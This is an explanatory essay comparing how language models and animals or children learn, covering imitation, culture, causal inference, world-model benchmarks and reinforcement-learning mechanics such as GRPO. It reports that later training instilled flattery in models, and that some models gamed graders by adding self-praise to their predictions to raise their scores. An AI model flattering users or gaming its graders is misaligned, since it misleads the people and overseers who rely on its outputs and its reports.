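Patel objected that evolution supplies a way of finding knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. He also suggested an answer, which is that pretraining might build something better at learning, in which case it would also have found a learning algorithm.

In-context learning shows that this is at least partly right, since a pretrained network can work out a task from ten examples, which a network with random weights cannot do. But what the model learns in context disappears when the context ends, whereas an animal keeps what it learns. Later reinforcement learning still changes the model's weights by gradient descent, a rule that developers chose and pretraining does not alter. Pretraining changes where that slower learning starts, but a better starting point does not necessarily make learning faster, as Shuvaev and colleagues found with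 their compressed networks.

The first limit may not last. Patel argues that in-context learning emerged because training rewarded models for processing long sequences, so a model that could carry information across many contexts might learn to learn over longer periods in the same way. Karpathy was doubtful when Patel put a version of this to him. He said that a model restarts from the same weights every time, whereas people seem to move some of the day's experience into lasting memory while they sleep. He suggested that a model could review what had happened, generate practice material from it and train a small set of personal weights. This would be a second inner loop, designed by engineers rather than produced by pretraining.

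### Motives, and the order of construction

Patel noticed that AI companies reverse the order seen in animals by building an imitator first and adding rewards afterwards. The reversal matters most for motives, which an animal has from the start.

Karpathy's *The space of minds* compares the pressures that shaped animal intelligence with those that shaped language models. Animals had to survive in a dangerous world, and most of the pressures he names follow from that, including fear, anger, curiosity, play, and drives for status and power. A language model is shaped mostly by imitating text. Reinforcement learning then pushes it to guess what a task rewards, and testing on large numbers of users pushes it towards flattery. An animal may die if it fails at any one essential task, which selects against large gaps in its abilities, whereas a model can be excellent at programming and still miscount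 the letters in a word.

The list gives some reason to doubt that a model will have an animal's drive for power by default. Later training may still instil unsafe motives, and it has already instilled a motive to flatter that nobody intended.

In Patel's November 2025 interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever recalled reading about a man who lost part of this inheritance when brain damage removed his emotions. The man still spoke well and could solve small puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever took this to mean that emotions contribute to something like a value function, which in reinforcement learning estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. For example, a chess player who loses a piece can tell that the move was bad before the game ends.

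Sutskever thought pretraining might supply an equivalent if developers could extract everything from it, but he was not sure. Internet text describes what people want and regret in enormous detail. But a model that can predict those descriptions may not use them to guide its own choices, and one story about one patient is weak evidence either way.

### Learning from few examples

Sutskever's main claim in the interview was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, which is looking for a different way to train AI. According to The Decoder, he later clarified that scaling up current methods will keep bringing improvements but something important will still be missing.

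Sutskever considered whether evolution could explain why people learn from less data than models do, and accepted that it might for some skills. Our ancestors had to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so people could have inherited a great deal that helps with both. Teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, but they already see very well, and Sutskever thinks he could recognise cars well enough for driving when he was five. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, yet people learn them reliably from little data. This suggested to him that people have a better method of learning. He also included language, with less confidence. It is his weakest example, since Zador thinks the brain's language areas may come with some useful structure.

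Sutskever's argument counts against priors for particular skills. It does not rule out a more general inheritance, such as good learning rules, curiosity and a reliable sense of whether one is making progress, which could help a child with algebra as much as with finding food. Sutskever's better method of learning must have come from somewhere, and evolution is the obvious candidate. His argument therefore fits well with Patel's suggestion that evolution mainly supplies a way to learn, but it counts against the idea that pretraining has already supplied the same thing.

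People also come to programming after many years of other learning. Sutskever compared two students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and one who practises for 100, does very well and goes on to have the better career. He said models are more like the first. Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours, and Sutskever answered that such students have the "it" factor, which doesn't explain the difference. A fair test would compare an educated adult with a pretrained model, which can also learn some tasks from ten examples.

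This objection has limited force, because Sutskever can start counting a person's data at birth. He said that by 15, a person has taken in a tiny fraction of the data that a model gets and knows much less, but understands what they know more deeply and would not make the mistakes that models make.

For language, researchers have tested how much of that gap is unavoidable. In the BabyLM challenge, a competition that began in 2023, entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, about as many as a child meets by early adolescence. Llama 3 had roughly 150,000 times as much. The organisers reported that the winning models of 2023 did better than models trained on trillions of words on tests that focused on grammar and language understanding. Entrants could train on the text as many times as they liked, which a child cannot do. Even so, the result suggests that models need much of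 their training text for facts and breadth, and far less for grammar. The result does not address mathematics and programming, which are Sutskever's stronger cases.

Sutskever himself named a possible obstacle, which is that human neurons may do more computation than researchers assume. If so, people might learn more from each example partly because their brains do more computation on it. He also said he has ideas about the missing principle but can't discuss them for commercial reasons, so nobody outside his company can judge whether the principle exists.

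### Pope's objection to the analogy

Some AI safety researchers expect a trained AI's abilities to leap ahead, as human abilities did once evolution had produced brains that learn quickly. They call this the sharp left turn, and warn that it may be too sudden for safety methods to keep up. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that human abilities leapt ahead for a reason that does not apply to AI training.

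Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only small genetic changes carry over to the next generation. Pope calculates that a human brain, at a conservative two updates a second, makes about 1.2 billion updates in a generation of 20 years, while evolution makes one. If culture preserves even a ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, it accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do. On his account, people found a way to preserve what they learned, rather than suddenly becoming much better learners.

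Evolution ran millions of short-lived learners and adjusted their design a little after each generation, but most of what each one learned was lost when it died. AI developers put most of their computation into one large network and keep its weights. Pope concludes that AI systems therefore have no comparable amount of wasted learning to recover.

Pope's argument is persuasive about the weights, but in-context learning complicates it. When a conversation ends, the model loses whatever it worked out, much as each generation of animals loses what it learned. The loss is far smaller, since even a context of a million tokens is about a thousandth of the billion updates in Pope's argument. A model that could keep those results would undergo a milder version of the change that culture made for people. Pope thinks rapid progress could also come from AI systems that contribute to AI research or that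 seek out new training data for themselves. He expects both routes to be less abrupt than the human case and easier to study in advance.

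## What people learn by imitation and from their culture

Pope's argument depended on culture, which lets people keep some of what earlier generations learned. People write to pass on what they know, so a model pretrained on their writing may get something closer to a cultural inheritance than to a genome. This would fit with the many facts a pretrained model stores, since a genome has no room for them.

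Patel pointed out in October 2025 that people did not invent the language they speak, the legal system they live under or most of the technology in their phones. He wrote that passing such things on is more like imitation learning than like reinforcement learning from scratch.

The comparison supports those who reject the ceiling claim. Every scientist who overturned a field had first absorbed a great deal of existing human knowledge, so inheriting such knowledge cannot by itself prevent discovery. But those scientists could learn from their own actions before anyone taught them, whereas a language model learns from human culture first.

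### Seal hunting and squirrels

In the interview with Sutton, Patel brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who explains human success by cumulative culture, the build-up of skills over many generations. The example was hunting seals in the Arctic. A hunter has to find the seal, catch it and prepare the meat so that it is safe to eat. The hunter also needs equipment. According to Canadian Mysteries' *Arctic Homeland*, the Inuit made harpoon lines from animal skins, and floats from sealskin to stop a harpooned animal from sinking.

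Henrich argues that nobody could work all this out by reasoning. A young hunter has to copy the elders and can then perhaps make small adjustments, which the next generation copies. In Arizona State University's 2019 account of an experiment he worked on, the anthropologist Robert Boyd similarly says that kayaks and fishing weirs are hard to understand even with modern science, yet people in small villages devised them without libraries or laboratories.

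Sutton told Patel that he thought about this the same way, but he called culture "a small thing" on top of trial-and-error learning and learning to predict. Shortly before, Patel had argued that researchers who want to reproduce human intelligence should study what makes people different, because no animal can go to the moon or make semiconductors. Sutton had answered that understanding a squirrel would get someone almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and that language is a thin veneer.

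Sutton and Patel were partly answering different questions. Sutton was asking what has to work first, and a child who could not learn from the results of her own movements would never learn to use a harpoon. Patel was asking what accounts for human achievements. Imitation and culture could be a thin layer that depends on everything beneath it and still explain most of the difference between a squirrel and an engineer. Sutton may have come to rate language models a little more highly since then. According to Sequoia Capital's summary of its 2026 conversation with him, he puts them at roughly a quarter of intelligence, though nobody has a way to measure such a fraction.

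### Whether anyone shows an infant the right action

Sutton also made the stronger claim that imitation is not a basic way of learning. Patel had suggested that babies try to shape their mouths to sound like their mothers. Sutton answered that babies wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone giving them examples of those movements. He said a baby may want to make the same sound as its mother, but it has no example of the action that would produce it. When Patel mentioned school, Sutton said nobody should base a theory on formal schooling because it is an exception, and squirrels learn about the world without it.

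Karpathy (2025) accepts a narrower version of this in *Animals vs Ghosts*. Animals watch demonstrations, but no other animal operates their bodies for them while they learn. The nearest case he could think of was a parent holding a child's hand to show how a spoon works, and he was unsure whether the child's brain learns from the movement itself or only observes it. In supervised learning, by contrast, the training data specifies the correct output, as it does for every token in pretraining.

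The difference is real, but it may have more to do with bodies than with good ways to learn. A baby who hears a word still has to discover which movements of the tongue and lips produce it. A language model doesn't have this problem, because it reads and writes the same tokens. Infants may learn without target actions simply because their parents can't supply them. That doesn't show that a learner who could have them would be better off without them.

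Karpathy proposed a closer machine counterpart to the way people learn from one another. A developer could put a mathematics problem and a person's worked solution in the model's context, let the model write its own solution, and reward it if the answer is correct. The model would then see a demonstration without having to reproduce it word for word. Patel also accepted that people do not predict tokens when they learn from others, but noted that they do not collect a single numerical reward either.

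He went further and described imitation learning as reinforcement learning with very short episodes, in which the model guesses one token and gets a reward for accuracy. This stretches the term, because in ordinary reinforcement learning an action can change what happens next, whereas in pretraining the next token is the same whatever the model guessed.

### Copying steps that do nothing

Experiments with older children count against the view that imitation is marginal in people. *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005) compared 12 young chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary with 16 children aged three and four at nurseries in Scotland. They watched a person use a stick to get a reward out of a box. She first pushed the stick into a hole in the top, where a barrier kept it from reaching the reward, and then reached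 the reward through a hole at the front. One version of the box was opaque, and the other was clear, so the barrier was visible.

Six of the chimpanzees had the opaque box first, and a median of 59 per cent of their stick insertions went into the useless top hole. With the clear box this fell to 6 per cent. The six that started with the clear box mostly ignored the useless hole, and continued to do so when the box was opaque. The children put between 71 and 80 per cent of their insertions into the useless hole whichever box they had, even though the experimenter had told them to do whatever they thought necessary and had left the room.

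The chimpanzees' behaviour also bears on Sutton's claim that imitation is absent from animal learning. With the opaque box, they copied steps whose purpose they could not see, and they tended to open a door on the front by whichever of two methods they had watched. Some primatologists reply that chimpanzees naturally poke sticks into holes and may have learned only where to poke. This explains the door result less easily, although the chimpanzees could have been copying how the door moved rather than how the person moved. *Copying results and copying actions in the process of social learning* (2005) reports that chimpanzees mainly reproduced results while children often reproduced actions, so Sutton is closer to the truth about other apes than about people.

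Sutton had asked Patel about the first six months of life, and studies of three-year-olds can't answer that question. Horner and Whiten cite research on delayed imitation in infants aged 6 to 24 months, while children seem to start copying useless steps in their second year. Much of an infant's early learning could well be trial and error, as Sutton says, and imitation may become important soon afterwards.

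Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, tried to stop children from copying useless steps. They trained 63 children aged three to five to spot such steps, like tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid, and praised children who called the tapping silly. An adult then took a toy turtle out of a new, largely transparent object, again including a useless step, and left the child alone to get the turtle out. The children still performed the useless step far more often than children who had to find the turtle without a demonstration. The odds were 147 times higher on one object and five times higher on the object with the weakest effect.

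Next the experimenter pretended that the study was over. He said he was in a hurry and asked each child to check whether his assistant had put the turtles back. The children copied less on one of the three objects, though still much more than the untaught children, and their copying did not fall significantly on the other two. In a further test, the experimenter warned 29 new children that he might do something "silly and extra" and told them not to copy it. They copied about as much as before, although the group was too small to rule out a moderate reduction.

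Lyons and colleagues concluded that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions as causally necessary. In line with this explanation, children mostly left out the useless step when it was on a separate object that did not touch the one containing the turtle. Of the children who copied an adult's useless turn of a cage, 78 per cent chose an easier way to turn it than the awkward handle the adult had used.

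Later evidence suggests that mistaken beliefs about causes are only part of the explanation. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* describes a task with familiar objects, which left little room for such mistakes, yet 62 per cent of the children copied a useless action at least once. Children who copied an action later rated it as sillier than did children who had not copied it. Copying also increased with age. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2015) found that children criticised a puppet less for leaving out a useless step when the context differed from that of the original demonstration, which suggests that the children saw the step as a local rule. *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports high levels of such copying in both children and adults who did not know they were being studied.

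One theory is that people copy everything first and drop the unnecessary parts later, as experience shows that they can. AI companies work in roughly the same order, with pretraining followed by reinforcement learning, so this order is less unnatural than a comparison with squirrels suggests. The resemblance is incomplete because children copy to achieve a goal, such as getting the turtle, and start improving on the demonstration immediately, while a model in pretraining has no such goal.

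### Improving a wheel without understanding it

Henrich's account implies that a group can improve a technology that none of its members understands. Maxime Derex, Boyd and their colleagues tested this by asking French university students to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, and the students could move a weight along each one. A wheel is easier to spin when the weights are closer to its centre, and it can get a better start when its balance is off-centre.

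The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each had five attempts, and everyone after the first saw the previous person's last two wheels and their scores. On their final attempt, the first students' wheels took about 29 seconds on average and the fifth students' took about 25. The fastest possible wheel would have taken about 23. After their attempts, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which of each pair would win. The first students scored 4.6 on average and the fifth students scored 4.5, so understanding had not improved along with the wheels.

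Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* quotes an outside researcher, Olivier Morin, who admired the experiment but warned that imperfect understanding is not the same as none. The students avoided changes that would have made both the start and the spin worse, so they were not tinkering at random. They also had a score for every wheel they inherited. The result is therefore evidence that copying works when combined with trial and error, but it offers little evidence about copying alone. Internet text contains many designs and opinions without such scores.

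In another 14 chains, each student could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked. The wheels improved at a similar rate, but the theories seemed to narrow what people tried. The 15 students who inherited a theory about how easily the wheel spins mostly built compact, balanced wheels. Compared with students without a theory, they then did better on questions about spin and worse on questions about balance. The 17 who inherited a theory about balance built lopsided wheels, and they did better on balance and worse on spin.

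Only six of the 56 students who inherited a theory got one that covered both factors. In this task, knowing more about one factor made up for knowing less about the other, so the students' narrower understanding did not make their wheels slower. The researchers point out that this is unlikely to hold for something like a bow, where many more factors matter.

The theories may not be the only reason these students understood less. Students who inherited a theory also inherited their predecessors' wheels, and a predecessor who believed in balanced wheels may well have passed on balanced wheels. Among students without a theory, those who had built only balanced wheels also understood spin better than balance. This suggests that people understood less because they had tried fewer kinds of wheel, which is the limited-exploration version of the ceiling claim. If so, the problem could be fixed, since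 a person with the wrong theory could still learn about balance if something induced them to build a lopsided wheel.

### What teaching does to exploration

Teaching can narrow exploration even when everything the teacher says is true. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (2011), Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues gave 85 preschoolers at a science museum a toy made of coloured pipes. One pipe squeaked when pulled. The toy also had a hidden light, a pad that played notes and a mirror inside a tube.

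The experimenter told 25 of the children that she would show them how her toy worked, then made it squeak. The others formed three groups of 20. One group saw the same lesson, but the experimenter broke off immediately afterwards, saying she had forgotten to do something. Another saw her discover the squeak, apparently by accident. The last group saw no demonstration. Every child was then told they could play and try to figure out how the toy worked.

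| | Full lesson | Interrupted lesson | Apparent accident | No demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time playing | 119 seconds | 180 seconds | 133 seconds | 206 seconds |
| Different actions tried | 4.0 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| Other functions found, out of 3 | 0.72 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.15 |

The children who had the full lesson also spent 68 per cent of their playing time on the squeaker, compared with 53 per cent after the interrupted lesson and 38 per cent after the apparent accident. They tried fewer actions even in the first minute, so stopping sooner does not fully explain why they tried fewer overall.

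Bonawitz and colleagues argue that the children were being reasonable. A helpful teacher who knew about a light would probably have shown it, so her not showing one is evidence that there is no light. Suppose a child thinks there is an even chance of a second function, and that a teacher would demonstrate it nine times out of ten if it existed. After a lesson that shows only the squeak, the chance of a second function falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 9 per cent. An accidental squeak is not evidence about a second function, so the chance stays at 50 per cent.

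In a second experiment, children also explored less after overhearing a lesson given to another child, but not after watching one given to an adult. This fits the explanation, because a teacher might leave out something an adult already knows.

The experiment measured a few minutes of play with one toy, so it cannot show that teaching limits what children eventually discover. The mechanism also may not carry over to language models. The children explored less because of what they inferred about a teacher's intentions, whereas a pretrained model could neglect an unusual action simply because people seldom write about it. The effect on later learning would be similar, though, because a learner gets no reward from an action it never tries.

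Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist, regards language models as a cultural technology, like writing or libraries. In 2023, she argued with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy that such models transmit what people already know but do not seek the truth as children do. She made the cultural comparison again in *Science* in 2025, with Henry Farrell and others. The contrast with children fits a base model fairly well, because pretraining rewards the model for predicting a common mistake as much as for predicting a fact. But it somewhat overstates how much children seek the truth. They explore a new toy eagerly, but they also copy steps they consider silly, and a confident adult can persuade them that there is nothing left to find.

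Gopnik's view is compatible with using pretraining as a starting point. People learn their culture from others and then test parts of it against the world, and an AI system could do the same if its later training supplied the tests. Her view gives more reason to doubt that training on more text alone will lead a model to test its beliefs.

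## Whether predicting people teaches a model what actions cause

To test a belief, a learner has to predict the result of an action and then observe the actual result. Sutton's most basic objection to language models is that they make no such predictions. Someone who has read every cookbook can predict what a chef would do next with a pan of butter, but Sutton doubts that this amounts to knowing what will happen to the butter.

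This is why Sutton told Patel that a prior is a guess about some truth, and that next-token prediction provides no such truth. An agent can check what it knows against reward, which shows which actions were right, or against events, which show whether its predictions came true. He thinks a language model can do neither. Predicting a token doesn't count as a goal, because it changes nothing in the world, and the model predicts what a person would say rather than what the world would do. He concludes that the model has no prior knowledge.

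Patel answered that a model will predict how a user might reply if asked. Sutton said that a different reply would still not surprise the model, by which he meant that the model would not change as a result. Patel also mentioned models that abandon a failing approach halfway through a maths problem and start again. That is a change in response to something unexpected, though it lasts only as long as the context.

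The weakest step in Sutton's argument is the claim that a language model predicts only what people would say. The training text also records what happened after people acted. A saved terminal session, for example, shows a command followed by the computer's output, and a network can predict that output well only if it has learned something about how computers respond. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that next-token training is not aimed at learning how any environment works, but that the text is full of actions and their consequences. Pretraining therefore mixes predictions about people with predictions about the world, and the training objective does not separate them.

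### Patel's two replies

Patel's comparison of imitation with reinforcement learning in one-token episodes is exact when the reward is scaled appropriately. Suppose a model draws a token at random from its own probabilities and receives a reward only if the token matches the one in the text. If the model gave the text's token probability p, it succeeds a fraction p of the time. Standard reinforcement learning multiplies the adjustment that makes the chosen token more likely by the reward. If the reward for each success is 1/p, the average multiplier is p × 1/p = 1, so the average adjustment is exactly the one made by ordinary next-token training. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) equivalently describes supervised training as reinforcement learning on a fixed set of examples where every demonstrated token gets the same credit.

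The equivalence Patel describes holds for one token at a time, but it does not answer Sutton's complaint about consequences. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) points out that the context for each guess still comes from the demonstration, so a model that guesses "salt" where the recipe has "sugar" never learns what salt would have done to the cake.

Patel's other reply is stronger. He concedes that what a person was likely to say is not ground truth, but asks whether a model of people helps a system learn from ground truth later. Sutton gave a reason to think it could when he told Patel that people can supply prior knowledge in reinforcement learning, because reward defines the right thing to do and so makes the knowledge checkable. By that standard, a pretrained model's habits become prior knowledge as soon as a developer adds a reward. But those habits could already be right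 or wrong before then, just as the cookbook reader's beliefs about butter were true or false before she started cooking.

Patel's evidence is narrower than his claim, however. He cites mathematics and programming, but Sutton makes an exception for mathematics, where a system can calculate the consequences of its assumptions and can have the goal of finding a proof. In the physical world, Sutton says, a system has to learn the consequences. It remains unclear how much a model can learn about them from records of other people's actions.

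### When a guess becomes evidence

An imitator learns P(a | h), the probability that a demonstrator takes action a after history h. An agent predicting the effect of its own action needs P(o | h, do(a)), the probability of outcome o if the agent sets the action to a. Records of other people give P(o | h, a), which is how often o followed when a demonstrator chose a after h. These last two probabilities can differ if the demonstrator knew something that the record leaves out.

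*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows this with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. In the recordings, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

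When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty. If θ stands for the box that holds the prize, the two calculations are:

- P(prize | a) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ | a) = 1
- P(prize | do(a)) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ) = 1/2

When an expert who knows where the prize is makes a choice, a model can correctly infer that the prize is there. The model's own choice provides no information about the prize's location, so the odds should stay even. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake of treating that choice as evidence a self-delusion. More recordings of experts would not correct it, because every recording would show a prize.

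Failure does not necessarily correct this error either. Ortega and colleagues also simulated five slot machines, of which the best pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert plays the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose an imitator plays machine 3 and loses. A loss is three times as likely if machine 3 is not the best, but an expert is six times as likely to play it if it is. An imitator that treats its own choice as an expert's therefore doubles the odds that machine 3 is the best, and its estimate of that probability rises from 20 to 33 per cent. After three straight losses on the machine, the estimate reaches 67 per cent. If the imitator ignores its own choice and counts only the loss, the estimate correctly falls to about 8 per cent after the first play.

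In two of three sample runs of 20 rounds, imitators that made the mistake settled on a wrong machine. Imitators that avoided it were mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

For a language model, the hidden information is whatever the writer knew or intended. The model predicts each token from its own earlier words and the user's in the same way. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that keeps announcing cheeseburgers after the customer has said the menu is tacos. The same mechanism might contribute to invented references, because people who write down a reference have usually looked it up, and a model that has guessed one may continue as if it had too.

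The problem disappears if the context already reveals what the expert knew, because the expert's choice then adds no information. Ortega and colleagues think many practical cases are close to this. For other cases, they propose letting the model act during training and asking the expert what they would have done at each point. Once the model departs from a recording, the recording no longer shows what the expert would have done. Another recording that begins with the model's action may come from a case where the prize was elsewhere. They leave open the problem of learning from recordings alone.

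Learning from experience can avoid this problem. A player who doesn't know where the prize is will find a frog half the time, and a model trained on those attempts will learn the correct odds. This is a good argument for adding experience to human data, but a much weaker one against starting with human data.

### Learning to experiment from records

Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of causation, has argued that a system that only fits observed data can learn only associations. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) reply in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that some of the data describe experiments, and that the results are still experimental evidence for someone who only reads about them.

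The researchers tested this with five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed in each episode. An agent had five turns to set variables and watch the others, and then had to make one particular variable as high as possible. They trained it purely to imitate an expert. In the training episodes D never affected E, even indirectly, but in the tests D was on the strongest route to E. The agent still earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices were also closer to the expert's than those of simple rules based on correlations or on whichever earlier action had produced the highest value.

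In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The agent learned to experiment on exactly those five, even when that combination had never appeared in training.

This is compatible with the two-box example because the expert here discovers the links through experiments that appear in the recording, so the imitator can see everything the expert's later choices depend on. Records of people finding something out may therefore be much better training material than records of people who already know it.

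The agent did much worse when the researchers removed the experimental turns or only let it watch the variables. It also needed variety in training. It handled new patterns of links well after training on 1,277 different ones, less well after 428, and poorly after 195, when it seemed to be memorising.

Lampinen and colleagues then tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next token. They gave it a text game in which colour, shape or texture determined the reward, but the model wasn't told which. In each of three trials, the model could make one of three identical objects unique in some respect and see whether choosing it earned a reward. It then had to choose among three objects that were each unique in a different way. The prompt contained four example games in which only two of the features determined the reward, and the test used the third.

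The model passed only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. It also did worse when the expert in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as it found the answer. When texture was the held-out feature, those examples never showed the expert trying texture or failing more than once, and performance collapsed. So pretraining on text can prepare a model to learn a method of experimenting from examples, though this model had very few experiments to choose from, and the researchers had picked its prompt as the best of ten.

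### Predicting unfamiliar environments

Later tests used environments with less obvious rules. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared 517 people with five reasoning models in 43 small grid worlds. Each player explored a world without reward, then had to fill in a hidden part of the grid, notice when a rule changed, or reach a target arrangement. People did better on all three tasks. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the human score for each problem was the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, while each model had only one.

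How the models explored is more informative than their scores. People reset every world at least once and tended to repeat similar actions afterwards, as if checking a hypothesis. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43 worlds. The models also often kept to rules they had inferred even after seeing evidence against them, which is close to what Sutton meant when he said that nothing surprises a language model. But these models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. They had also been trained further after pretraining, so the results cannot show what pretraining alone provides.

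*WorldPrediction* (2025) reports a similar gap on video. The best models at the time scored 57 per cent on questions about how actions change a scene and 38 per cent on planning a series of actions, while people scored 100 per cent on both. People had filtered the questions, which may have raised the human score.

Language models have read far more about computers than about invented grid worlds. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, tested whether models could predict how terminals, search engines, phone screens and other digital environments would respond to an agent's action. Over 2,170 cases, GPT-5.4 scored 58.25 out of 100 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56.59. Another language model graded each prediction against the real response for accuracy, format and three other qualities, so the scores are not percentages of correct predictions, but they do show that the models could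 predict consequences to some extent. Every model did worst on web search, where the top score was below 38. This is unsurprising, because a model cannot work out what a web page currently contains.

### Training on what happened next

The Qwen team also trained its own models on more than ten million records of actions and responses. Its 35-billion-parameter model improved from 47.73 to 56.39 on the same test, and its 397-billion-parameter model from 54.74 to 58.71. In a separate run, the team rewarded a model only for predicting terminals, and its score rose from 32.8 to 47.0 on terminals and from 20.2 to 32.0 on search.

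Part of such a gain could come from learning what graders reward. During training, the team saw models add self-praise to their predictions, such as a statement that an operation had completed successfully with every field correct, because this raised their grades. The team then based part of the reward on exact checks. *ObsSpec* (Montgomery, Zhang and Wang, 2026) does not use graders. Its model has only 0.6 billion parameters and trains alongside a terminal agent, and 66.4 per cent of its predictions matched the terminal's output exactly. A lenient grader cannot explain that result, though many of the outputs were probably easy to guess.

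Learning to predict responses also seems to help a model choose actions. After training that involved prediction but no tool use, the smaller Qwen model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 33.3 to 39.6 per cent. Its score on a test of calling software functions, a task not covered in the training data, rose from 62.3 to 71.3. The team compared the model with its earlier version, so any extra reinforcement learning might have produced some of the improvement.

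Patel had heard from researchers that simply fine-tuning a model on everything it observes works badly. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) suggests this happens because the usual training loss gives too much weight to noisy details. For each token, that loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token, so it grows without limit as p approaches zero. The paper instead uses 1 − p, which never exceeds 1, and ignores tokens that the model already predicts confidently. *Model What Matters* (2026) uses the agent's next response to select which parts of an observation are worth predicting.

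*WMLLM* (2026) comes closest to what Sutton said was missing. The model must predict the consequences of a proposed action before taking it, and the size of its error is used in its training. It is still a language model, so its training began with human text.

Learning to predict can also interfere with learning the task. *ECHO* (2026) describes terminal agents that learn from reward and from predicting the terminal's output at the same time. When the prediction loss had a weight of 0.1, the agents stopped improving or got worse. At 0.2, the agents in some runs ended up taking actions whose output was easy to predict and no longer useful. Those agents are close to what Sutton had described to Patel, a system that predicts accurately but does not have a goal.

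## How a pretrained model gets reinforcement learning started

Reinforcement learning can give a system a goal only if the system sometimes earns a reward. When every attempt fails, training has no successful behavior to reinforce, so the next attempts fail too. Researchers call this the cold-start problem.

Suppose a task has one correct answer, 50 tokens long, and an untrained network picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. Its chance of producing the answer is 1 in 50,000⁵⁰, or about 10⁻²³⁵. Most real tasks accept many wordings, which improves the odds, but they are still negligible because almost all random strings of tokens are gibberish. If a base model gets the same task right 1 per cent of the time, its chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15 per cent. Training on a few dozen such tasks will therefore produce successes almost immediately.

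This supports Patel's claim that developers could not have trained Olympiad-level models from random weights, at least if they rewarded only complete, correct answers. It does not show that the head start has to come from people. Easier practice tasks, partial credit, or experience copied from another machine, as Sutton expects for robots, would also raise the chance of a first success.

### Comparing attempts at the same question

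Developers now often use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to estimate how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. GRPO has the model answer each question several times and compares the answers, so it doesn't need the second network.

A checker first gives each answer a reward, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The next step is to calculate each answer's advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

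Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i and G is the number of answers in the group. A group of 16 gives these advantages:

| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1 | −1 |
| 16 | 0 | none to score |

Training then makes every token in an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A rare success therefore has a large effect. Because all the tokens in an answer share one advantage, a pointless detour in a correct answer becomes more likely along with the useful steps.

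GRPO keeps the model from changing too fast in two ways. It compares the probability of each answer before and after the adjustment, and stops pushing that probability further once the ratio of the two has moved too far from 1. It also applies a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually an earlier copy of the model being trained.

When all 16 answers are wrong, each reward equals the average, so the numerator is zero. The denominator is also zero, and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) mentions a tiny constant that keeps the division stable. Every advantage is then zero, so the model learns nothing from the group about how to solve the problem. The advantages are also zero when all 16 answers are correct, but by then the model has little left to learn from that question.

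### How much a reward can teach

A reward of 1 or 0 carries at most one bit of information per attempt, however long the attempt is. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) gives the exact amount for a model that succeeds with probability p:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An attempt that either succeeds or fails yields at most one bit of information on average, when the success rate is one half. A success rate of one in eight yields 0.54 bits, and a rate of 1 per cent yields 0.08 bits. At one in a billion, an attempt yields only about 3 × 10⁻⁸ bits, because failure is almost certain.

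Patel pointed out that a single attempt may run to tens of thousands of tokens. In pretraining, by contrast, every token provides some information. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that each token provides up to 16 bits early on and about 3 bits for most of training. On that rough estimate, 10,000 tokens of text provide about 30,000 bits, while the reward for an attempt of the same length provides at most one. The model must also generate the attempt, which *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) explains is much more expensive than processing existing text.

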